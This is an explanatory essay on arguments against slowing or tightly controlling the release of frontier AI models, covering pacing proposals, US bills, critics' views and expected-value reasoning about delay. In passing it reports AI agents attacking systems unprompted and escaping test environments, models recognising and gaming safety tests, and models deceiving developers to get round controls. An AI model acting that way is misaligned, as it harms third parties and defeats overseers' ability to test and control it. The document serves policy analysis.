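# Arguments against slower or tightly controlled release of frontier AI models

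## What is being proposed, and who is against it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. A company can release a model to people outside the company by offering it in a product such as a chatbot, by giving other developers an interface on which to build their own software, or by publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a model with open weights, and the company cannot recall the weights. Companies also use their models internally, before releasing them or without releasing them at all, including to help build the next model.

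Until recently, a company decided more or less alone when to release a model and to whom. Many people now want to change that. Some proposals would slow the development of models, some would delay the release of finished models, and others would limit who can use a model after release. People tend to conflate these in public debate. But if the law makes a company wait three months before releasing a finished model, the company can spend those months training the next one at full speed. An argument against the delay may therefore not apply to a limit on training, and vice versa.

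### From disclosure to a full pause

The main proposals run, roughly, from mildest to strictest as follows.

| Proposal | What a company has to do | Slows development? | Delays release? | Limits users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish risk assessments and report serious incidents | No | No | No |
| Outside testing | Let independent evaluators examine its models and safety practices | No | Only if the tests must finish first | No |
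| Staged release | Release in steps, each to more users or with more capability, with checks between steps | No | Yes, for most users | For a time |
| Restricted access | Serve only vetted users or approved purposes | No | No | Yes |
| Pre-release approval, or licensing | Wait until a public authority permits release | Not directly | Yes | Only if the permit carries conditions |
| Limits on open weights | Keep the weights of the most capable models private | No | No | Yes: outsiders cannot run or alter the model on their own |
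| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | Yes | As a side effect | No |
| Full pause | Stop training more capable models | Stops it | Yes, for every new model | No |

The order is rough because much depends on the details. An approval that takes a week costs a company less than a vetting scheme that shuts out most of its customers for years. The proposals also overlap. For example, a law that requires outside testing and lets the tester block a release is in effect an approval system.

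Some ideas fit none of the rows. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proposal that would require a company to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in its own research. This would delay internal use but not public release, which it could even speed up. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who is cautious about new regulation, is unconvinced, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

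### Amodei's plan for pacing

The idea of slowing AI down goes back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a congressman who co-leads a bill to monitor AI self-improvement. The signers did not yet ask anyone to use those tools to slow development.

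Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask, two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Since about the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems had begun helping to build their own more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His remedy has three steps:

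1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such an agreement are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
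3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, China above all, while keeping their export controls on advanced chips.

Embedded evaluators let outsiders verify a promise to slow down, which is why Amodei calls them the key step, but they don't slow development themselves. Any slowdown would have to come from the agreements between companies and between governments, which in September had not been put into practice. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised the same access, and that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan.

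On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. In June he had asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and said that more aggressive rules might become necessary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November outline goes much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Such a company would have to assess the risks whenever it starts training a model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers could block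 internal training as well as release. After training a significantly more capable model, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up.

All five principles extend to what a company does with a model before any customer sees it, so a critic who argues only against delaying products will leave most of the proposal unanswered.

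Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of the rules to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. The company has also put off pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, from November to January at the earliest. This delay probably sets the company back more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both steps slow development, and the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls all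 these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

It is also unclear what a speed limit would forbid. Four weeks before the essay came out, Lorica asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline counts as recursive self-improvement, and whether it counts if the agent runs the experiments and picks the best results. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it applies to a particular new model for a particular period. But someone still has to decide which models are "significantly more capable" and which research counts as capabilities research.

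Most supporters of pacing do not want to halt AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. Opponents of pacing use the same three arguments. Amodei thinks they rule out a halt but leave room for a slowdown, while these opponents think they rule out both. Other critics think he asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of the legislative outline, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he calls the standard of responsible conduct that Anthropic sets for the industry "still woefully inadequate".

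### What Washington has done so far

Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework under which companies can let the government review frontier models before release. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

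In response to the summer's safety failures, President Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House on 29 September and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it formalises self-regulation as Washington's response. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking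 responsibility.

The Accord is one of the milder proposals, with disclosure and outside testing. Nothing in those four layers requires a company to slow development, hold back a release or turn a user away. The Accord has since become slightly stricter. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

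Three larger proposals are before Congress, and none had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require before release and in whether they cover development.

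The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the proposals. Its first version, from July, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would receive incident reports and license the private organisations that verify companies' safety practices. Reportable incidents would include the theft of model weights and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached and a clause overriding state law on three specific functions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety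 standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, is still talking to Trahan but has not yet endorsed the revision.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which is a problem for opponents who treat the harms of licensing as purely hypothetical.

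The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would sit inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is also the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow, or limit the inputs used to build them. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

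Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Congress will be friendlier to the bills then because Democrats will control both houses, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Trump will still be able to veto them.

Voters seem to lean the same way. The publication Transformer commissioned a poll for a series on the 2028 presidential election, and Hashim and colleagues report as its main finding that voters want the next president to back a slowdown of AI. Transformer's editor openly favours strong regulation, which is a reason for some caution about the framing. A bigger problem is that "a slowdown" could mean almost any row of the table above. Legislators can learn from the poll that the public is uneasy about the speed of AI, but not whether people would accept waiting six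 months for a better medical model.

### The opponents and what they stand to lose

The most powerful opponents are in government. Basu writes that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the day of the Accord Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. In Parekh's summary, Washington dismissed Amodei's September essay as a hoax when it appeared. But the administration has also made a company withdraw models, so it does not consistently defend free release. It seems to object to slowing the industry as a whole and to binding itself by statute, and much less to using its own discretion in a particular case.

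The heads of several AI companies endorsed the September essay, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Parekh notes that Huang and Amodei have also disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models. Slower training would mean fewer orders, at least for a while, and the tighter export controls that Amodei wants would cut Nvidia off from customers in China.

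Investors and open-source developers both worry about who would survive these rules. On the day of the first essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote, in a post Berkowitz quotes, that Amodei was in effect arguing for ending open-source AI and leaving Anthropic with "enormous technological and economic power". A developer who publishes weights has more to fear from most of these rules than a company that sells access, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded. An investor in a young company may reasonably expect that a large rival will find it easier to pay auditors and evaluators and to withstand a long wait.

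Chinese advisers have their own reasons to be suspicious, because Amodei's plan calls for Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds its chips from China.

Libertarian and economic writers usually have less money at stake. Many of them hold that the law should govern what people do with a technology rather than the technology itself. Lorica, who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, holds a moderate version of this view. By default, he would apply existing laws to AI applications, sector by sector. But he also supports security requirements for training, the reporting of serious incidents and real access for outside evaluators, and he considers short delays to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise. He is doubtful about bans on self-improvement and about coordinated slowdowns.

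Some people who take the dangers very seriously also object to particular measures, or to the people proposing them. Mowshowitz opposes any broad federal override of state laws on frontier AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow. In October, Politico gave that suspicion some support by publishing a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release. Amodei's November essay proposes far more than that draft did, so either his position changed quickly or the company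 says different things to different audiences.

Such interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The supporters have interests too. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay, and Musk, who endorsed the September essay, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

### The general form of the case

For all their differences, the opponents are making one kind of argument. Take any restriction R, and let A be the best alternative to it, which may be a different rule or no new rule at all. Write B for the benefits of a policy and C for its costs. The restriction is worth having only if

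B(R) − C(R) > B(A) − C(A).

An opponent of restriction can argue that its drawbacks, C(R), are large, that its benefits, B(R), are small or uncertain, or that some other tool, A, would do as well or better with fewer drawbacks.

Most of the familiar arguments are about the harm that slower or tightly controlled release would do. While a model sits unreleased, patients, scientists and firms can't benefit from it. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep a small one from starting, which reduces innovation. If the United States slows down and China does not, the American lead shrinks. Whoever controls the permits, or holds the models that others may not use, gains power over everybody else. These arguments apply to different measures. The argument about patients applies mainly to delayed release and restricted access, while the argument about China is strongest against pacing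 and a pause.

Opponents also argue that the benefits of restriction are small. If the dangers are speculative, a restriction prevents little harm. If attackers can get much the same help from another model, withholding this one removes only its marginal risk, the harm it would have added to what people could already do. And if regulators cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, their approval protects nobody. Uncertainty alone is a weaker objection, because an uncertain benefit can still be large on average if the potential harm is bad enough. Much of the debate is therefore about how bad, and how likely, the worst outcomes are.

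The remaining arguments hold that another tool would work better. Some opponents prefer iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early so that developers and society learn from real use. Others would rely on existing law for each sector, or on liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes but lets it decide when to release. These arguments work only if the better tool replaces the restriction, a condition that people who make them often skip, and many of these tools can be used alongside it. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, wants regulation in addition to product liability and says that neither is enough alone. Someone who offers liability as the alternative to approval has to show that, with liability in place, approval would add too little to justify its drawbacks.

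## Are the dangers well enough established to justify waiting?

Many opponents of restrictions on AI models begin by denying that anyone has shown there is much harm to prevent. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. Forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific basis.
2. Earlier alarms about AI turned out to be false.
3. Ordinary engineering can deal with the failures that do occur.
4. People who want to hold back a technology must first show that it is dangerous.

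The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which usually goes unstated. The other three alone show at most that the danger is uncertain, which doesn't rule out waiting.

### Huang's case for going faster

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this argument more loudly than anyone else in September 2026, in interviews and conference appearances in the two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. On a podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing societal collapse. Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton doesn't really disagree, having told CNN in August that such estimates are a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate a probability.

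However, Huang has made a forecast himself. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that this differs from his usual complaint that such forecasts are unscientific. That complaint is about the evidence for a forecast, whereas zero is itself a forecast. If nobody has the evidence to support 10 per cent, nobody has the evidence to support zero either. A person could also agree with Huang about 2030 and still worry about 2035, or about lesser harms such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

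Huang does not want companies to sell unsafe products. "If it's not ready, just hold it back," he said at a summit convened by King Charles (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). He thinks companies can and should make that decision themselves, as a matter of ordinary engineering. He described the process at the All-In Summit on 14 September, according to a condensed transcript published by the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). After an incident, engineers find the root cause and build the remedy into their procedures: better sandboxes (sealed environments in which to run a model), stricter operating conditions and continuous monitoring. Before a release, they evaluate the product, test it again, and check that nothing that used to work has broken. He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, which he considers a new label for existing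 techniques. Companies can use these internally as much as they like, provided they test the resulting product before releasing it.

Huang even accepts outside evaluators, and wants several so that they keep one another in check. But he wants no new legislation, as he said the day after the summit at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). His reason, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), is that market forces already discipline companies that sell unsafe products.

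Huang and Amodei are closer than the headlines suggest. Dina reports that Huang had earlier told companies to pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reports that Huang went further on Klein's programme, saying that if the labs insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down". So Huang accepts that loss of control would justify stopping, but he denies that it is happening and trusts the companies to notice if it does.

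"I think this is becoming a panic," David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This is a weak argument about danger because it describes the mood rather than the evidence, and people can panic about real threats. But it does raise a fair point about how to count warnings. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) describes several that came in quick succession. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk endorsed it. These people know one another's work and were reacting to the same events, so their warnings are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

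The charge of self-interest has the same limits. Huang suggested that the AI leaders "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). Shares in his own company, Nvidia, fell 3.4 per cent on the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown.

### The record of false alarms

Huang said of the people who predict doom, "Their track record is literally horrible." At the All-In Summit, he listed claims that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90 per cent of code within six to twelve months, that half of entry-level jobs would vanish within six to nine months, and that the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release.

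Hinton made the radiology forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and he was badly wrong. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) explains the mistake well. He argues that Hinton knew about image recognition but not about what radiologists do, which is much more than interpret images. On this view, AI experts go wrong when they predict things outside their field. That is a reason to discount Hinton's predictions about the collapse of society, which depends on power grids, armies and governments as well as on software, and to discount a chip maker's forecast about the end of the world just as much. It is a much weaker reason to discount what AI researchers say about whether their own agents will stay inside a sandbox.

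The next two items don't support Huang as well as he thinks. They resemble forecasts that Amodei made in 2025, but the deadlines differ. In March, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. That was too early for the world as a whole, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. His other forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, has not reached its deadline.

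More importantly, most of the list has nothing to do with danger. Someone who overestimates how fast hospitals will adopt software could still be right about cyberattacks. The list also contains only failures, and one could make an equally embarrassing list for the other side. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked the forecasts of a widely cited AI sceptic who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. This forecast was also about business, so its failure isn't evidence about whether AI is safe.

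At least one of Amodei's forecasts about danger can soon be checked. In September he warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. If nothing of the kind has happened by next spring, critics will count it as another failed prediction. They will be only partly right, because he described a possibility and gave six months as the shortest time it might take.

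GPT-2 is the most relevant case because its developer actually withheld it. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, often fluently. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, so it published only the smallest version, with about a twelfth as many parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, though the press reported that the company considered the model too dangerous to release.

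*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did while the full GPT-2 model was withheld. Surveys found that readers thought the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version. Researchers on extremism showed that a militant group could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. It also looked for misuse of the versions already released and found no strong evidence of any. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of similar size, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. This raises the question of marginal risk, or how much danger OpenAI's own release would add. After the full release, nobody traced a wave of disinformation to GPT-2.

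The alarm was false, at least for that model. Opponents of restriction can cite the episode as evidence that a capable developer can overestimate the danger of its own model, and that outsiders may copy the model before the developer has finished assessing the risk. But staged release also worked as its supporters intend, since the company checked for harm between steps, found little, and released the rest.

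OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were more premature than mistaken. The model wasn't good enough to make much difference, but by 2026 the harms OpenAI had listed were familiar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say in their report on AI safety that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, although data on how common it is remain limited.

GPT-2's harmless release in 2019 shows very little about whether the models of 2026 are safe to release. GPT-2 only produced text, which a person then had to act on. Today's models run as agents that use tools, write and execute programs, and work for hours without supervision.

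### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more careful case for scepticism. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades. A technology can be normal in this sense and still transform the world, as electricity did.

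Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy, which they call diffusion. Invention can happen very fast, but diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and trained workers around them, which took decades. In fields such as medicine, safety rules and the need for evidence slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite survey data from 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On their argument, if powerful AI spreads slowly, society will see most problems while they are still small.

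They also think that risk lies mainly in how people use a model. Suppose someone asks a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employees. The model can't distinguish marketing from phishing here, because the difference lies in what the sender does next. Defences such as email filters and security training can deal with phishing, and it makes little sense to demand a model that can't be misused.

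Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing their own goals a speculative risk. They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out through further research. This is a more modest claim than Huang's 0 per cent. They don't want governments to ignore such risks, but they object to policies that make sense only if the risk is real and do damage if it isn't.

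They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. It includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, improving defences against hackers, and building expertise in government. The alternative is nonproliferation, their word for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licensing and limits on open weights. They expect nonproliferation to fail as training becomes cheaper, and to leave society dependent on a few companies whose mistakes would affect everyone.

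In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their thesis in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. That scenario describes AI automating AI research and soon escaping human control. The two groups agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until something like a full substitute for human workers existed, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. They thought a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a company, would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

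This concession matters for proposals to slow AI down because slow diffusion offers little protection from something that happens inside an AI company, or from an agent that acts directly over the internet. It protects people from technology that hospitals, banks and offices have to adopt before it can do much damage. "Normal technology" is therefore a strong argument against delaying a medical chatbot, but it works against rules on internal use and recursive self-improvement only if the acceleration isn't happening.

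### What has happened in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which helped prompt Amodei's first essay, was not the only such incident. In December, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report on a planned European investigation, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These incidents show that agents can attack outsiders without instructions, which critics could previously dismiss as science fiction. The dispute is now about what such attacks mean. Huang would treat an escape as a failure of containment, to be fixed with better sandboxes. He may be right, since engineers have made aircraft very safe by investigating one crash after another. However, neither his other safeguard, testing before release, nor delaying a model's release protects against an agent that escapes during the tests. The incidents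 therefore support controls on training and internal use far more than they support keeping a finished model from customers. They don't show that a more capable model would cause a catastrophe in the same way, or that the agents had any lasting aim of their own.

The second piece of evidence is an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. The estimate is from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the following month.

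If the pace of improvement has doubled, a warning sign that used to appear a year before a dangerous capability would now appear six months before it. That weakens the assurance that society will see problems coming. The speedup also looks like an early form of the process that Narayanan and Kapoor agreed governments should watch for, except that it isn't secret.

But the finding has large gaps. It covers one company and tasks with clear measures of success, which may be the tasks where AI improves most easily. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Faster progress also isn't harmful in itself, since it brings forward useful models as well as dangerous ones, and the finding doesn't show whether safety research is speeding up too.

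The broadest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They came from more than one camp, with Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. According to the report, some risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". Hackers and groups linked to states are using AI in real attacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

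Those companies put the burden of proof on themselves. They added safeguards because they had failed to show that the models were safe, although they had not shown them to be dangerous. They still released the models without waiting for certainty.

Bengio and colleagues report a problem with testing that bears directly on Huang's case. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Engineers testing a bridge don't face this problem. The report, published in February, says that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's finding is evidence for the third possibility, at least at Anthropic. The report makes no policy recommendations, so anyone who cites it as a call for a slowdown is misreading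 it.

### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and societies set it differently for different products. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A software company can sell a new program immediately but may have to pay later if the program does damage. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to wrongly allow a product or wrongly hold it back, and on how easily people can correct each mistake.

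The lack of proof that frontier models are dangerous somewhat favours release, because if they were very dangerous, we would expect more damage by now. But the record is too short to show that the risk is very low. Suppose companies had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk. A standard statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit of that risk, with 95 per cent confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3 per cent per release, which would be alarming for a catastrophe. The next model will also be more capable than the ones in the record. No record could include human extinction, because nobody would survive to keep it.

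The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written on both sides of whether irreversible harm shifts the burden of proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, because inaction can cause serious harm too. If slower AI release delays a medical treatment, for example, the deaths of people waiting for it are also irreversible. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he defends extra caution where a harm would be both catastrophic and irreversible. How far that applies to AI depends on the kind of release, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but can't recall published weights.

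A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model now leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that risk which a delay would remove, and *D* the cost of the delay. Delay lowers the total expected loss only if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *D*.

The table shows the net benefit of waiting, *p* × *r* × *L* − *D*, for different values of *p* and *r*. It assumes that the loss from a six-month delay, *D*, is 1 and the loss from the catastrophe, *L*, is 1,000.

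| Probability of catastrophe | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay removes half of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1% | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 0 | +4 |
| 10% | +9 | +49 |

These numbers are made up, but the pattern is general. Delay can't be justified at Huang's probability of zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be, but looks obviously right at 10 per cent. It becomes justified somewhere around 1 per cent or a little below. Both sides' arguments depend on this probability, but nobody can tell from existing evidence whether it is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

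A person can accept Hinton's estimate and still reasonably oppose holding back the next model, because the estimate is the chance that AI causes societal collapse at all, not the chance that one particular release does. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over 50 models, each would carry about 0.2 per cent. A six-month delay would then do as much harm as it prevents if it removed half of that model's risk, and five times as much if it removed a tenth.

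The share *r* matters as much as *p* but gets much less attention. It may be close to zero if the company spends six months running tests that the model can recognise, and it could be negative if the delay lets a less careful rival catch up. Supporters of waiting need to say what people will learn or fix in that time. The loss *L* is also uncertain. Some people count all future generations in it, which makes *L* so large that any probability above zero justifies any delay. Most people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation.

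Cost is the easiest of the four quantities to change. A measure that costs a hundredth as much as the six-month delay and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 per cent. Few people who admit any risk at all would confidently put it lower. This may be why Huang can accept outside evaluators, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept audits, without agreeing with Amodei about the danger. The objection that the risk is speculative is strongest against long delays, licensing and a full pause, because these are the expensive proposals.

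## What is lost when a useful model arrives later?

If a useful model comes out a year later, its benefits start a year later, and so do the benefits of whatever people build with it. Some of those benefits are lives saved, and the model can't help people who die before it is released. A rule that holds back a useful model can therefore cause deaths, just as a dangerous model can, although it is harder to identify the people who died because of the delay.

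Supporters of slowing down know this argument. In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure was found. He wants to slow down anyway, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

A delay postpones some of a model's benefits and destroys others, though supporters of slower release usually reply that it destroys few. Suppose a model arrives in June instead of March. A mathematician who needed it for a proof gets the proof three months late and then has it for good. A company that would have saved $1 million a month with the model loses $3 million in savings, but saves as planned from June. A patient who dies in May, and whom the model would have helped to save, gets no benefit from its arrival in June. The harm done by a delay therefore depends mostly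 on how many people are in the patient's position.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the cost of delay twice, counting different people each time, and the results point in opposite directions.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who could ever live. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10 trillion stars, and support 10 billion people around each star. Every second of delay then loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.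 According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, though Bostrom's title referred to delay.

He made an exception for anyone who cares mainly about people already alive, since those people benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues on their behalf that going without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation.

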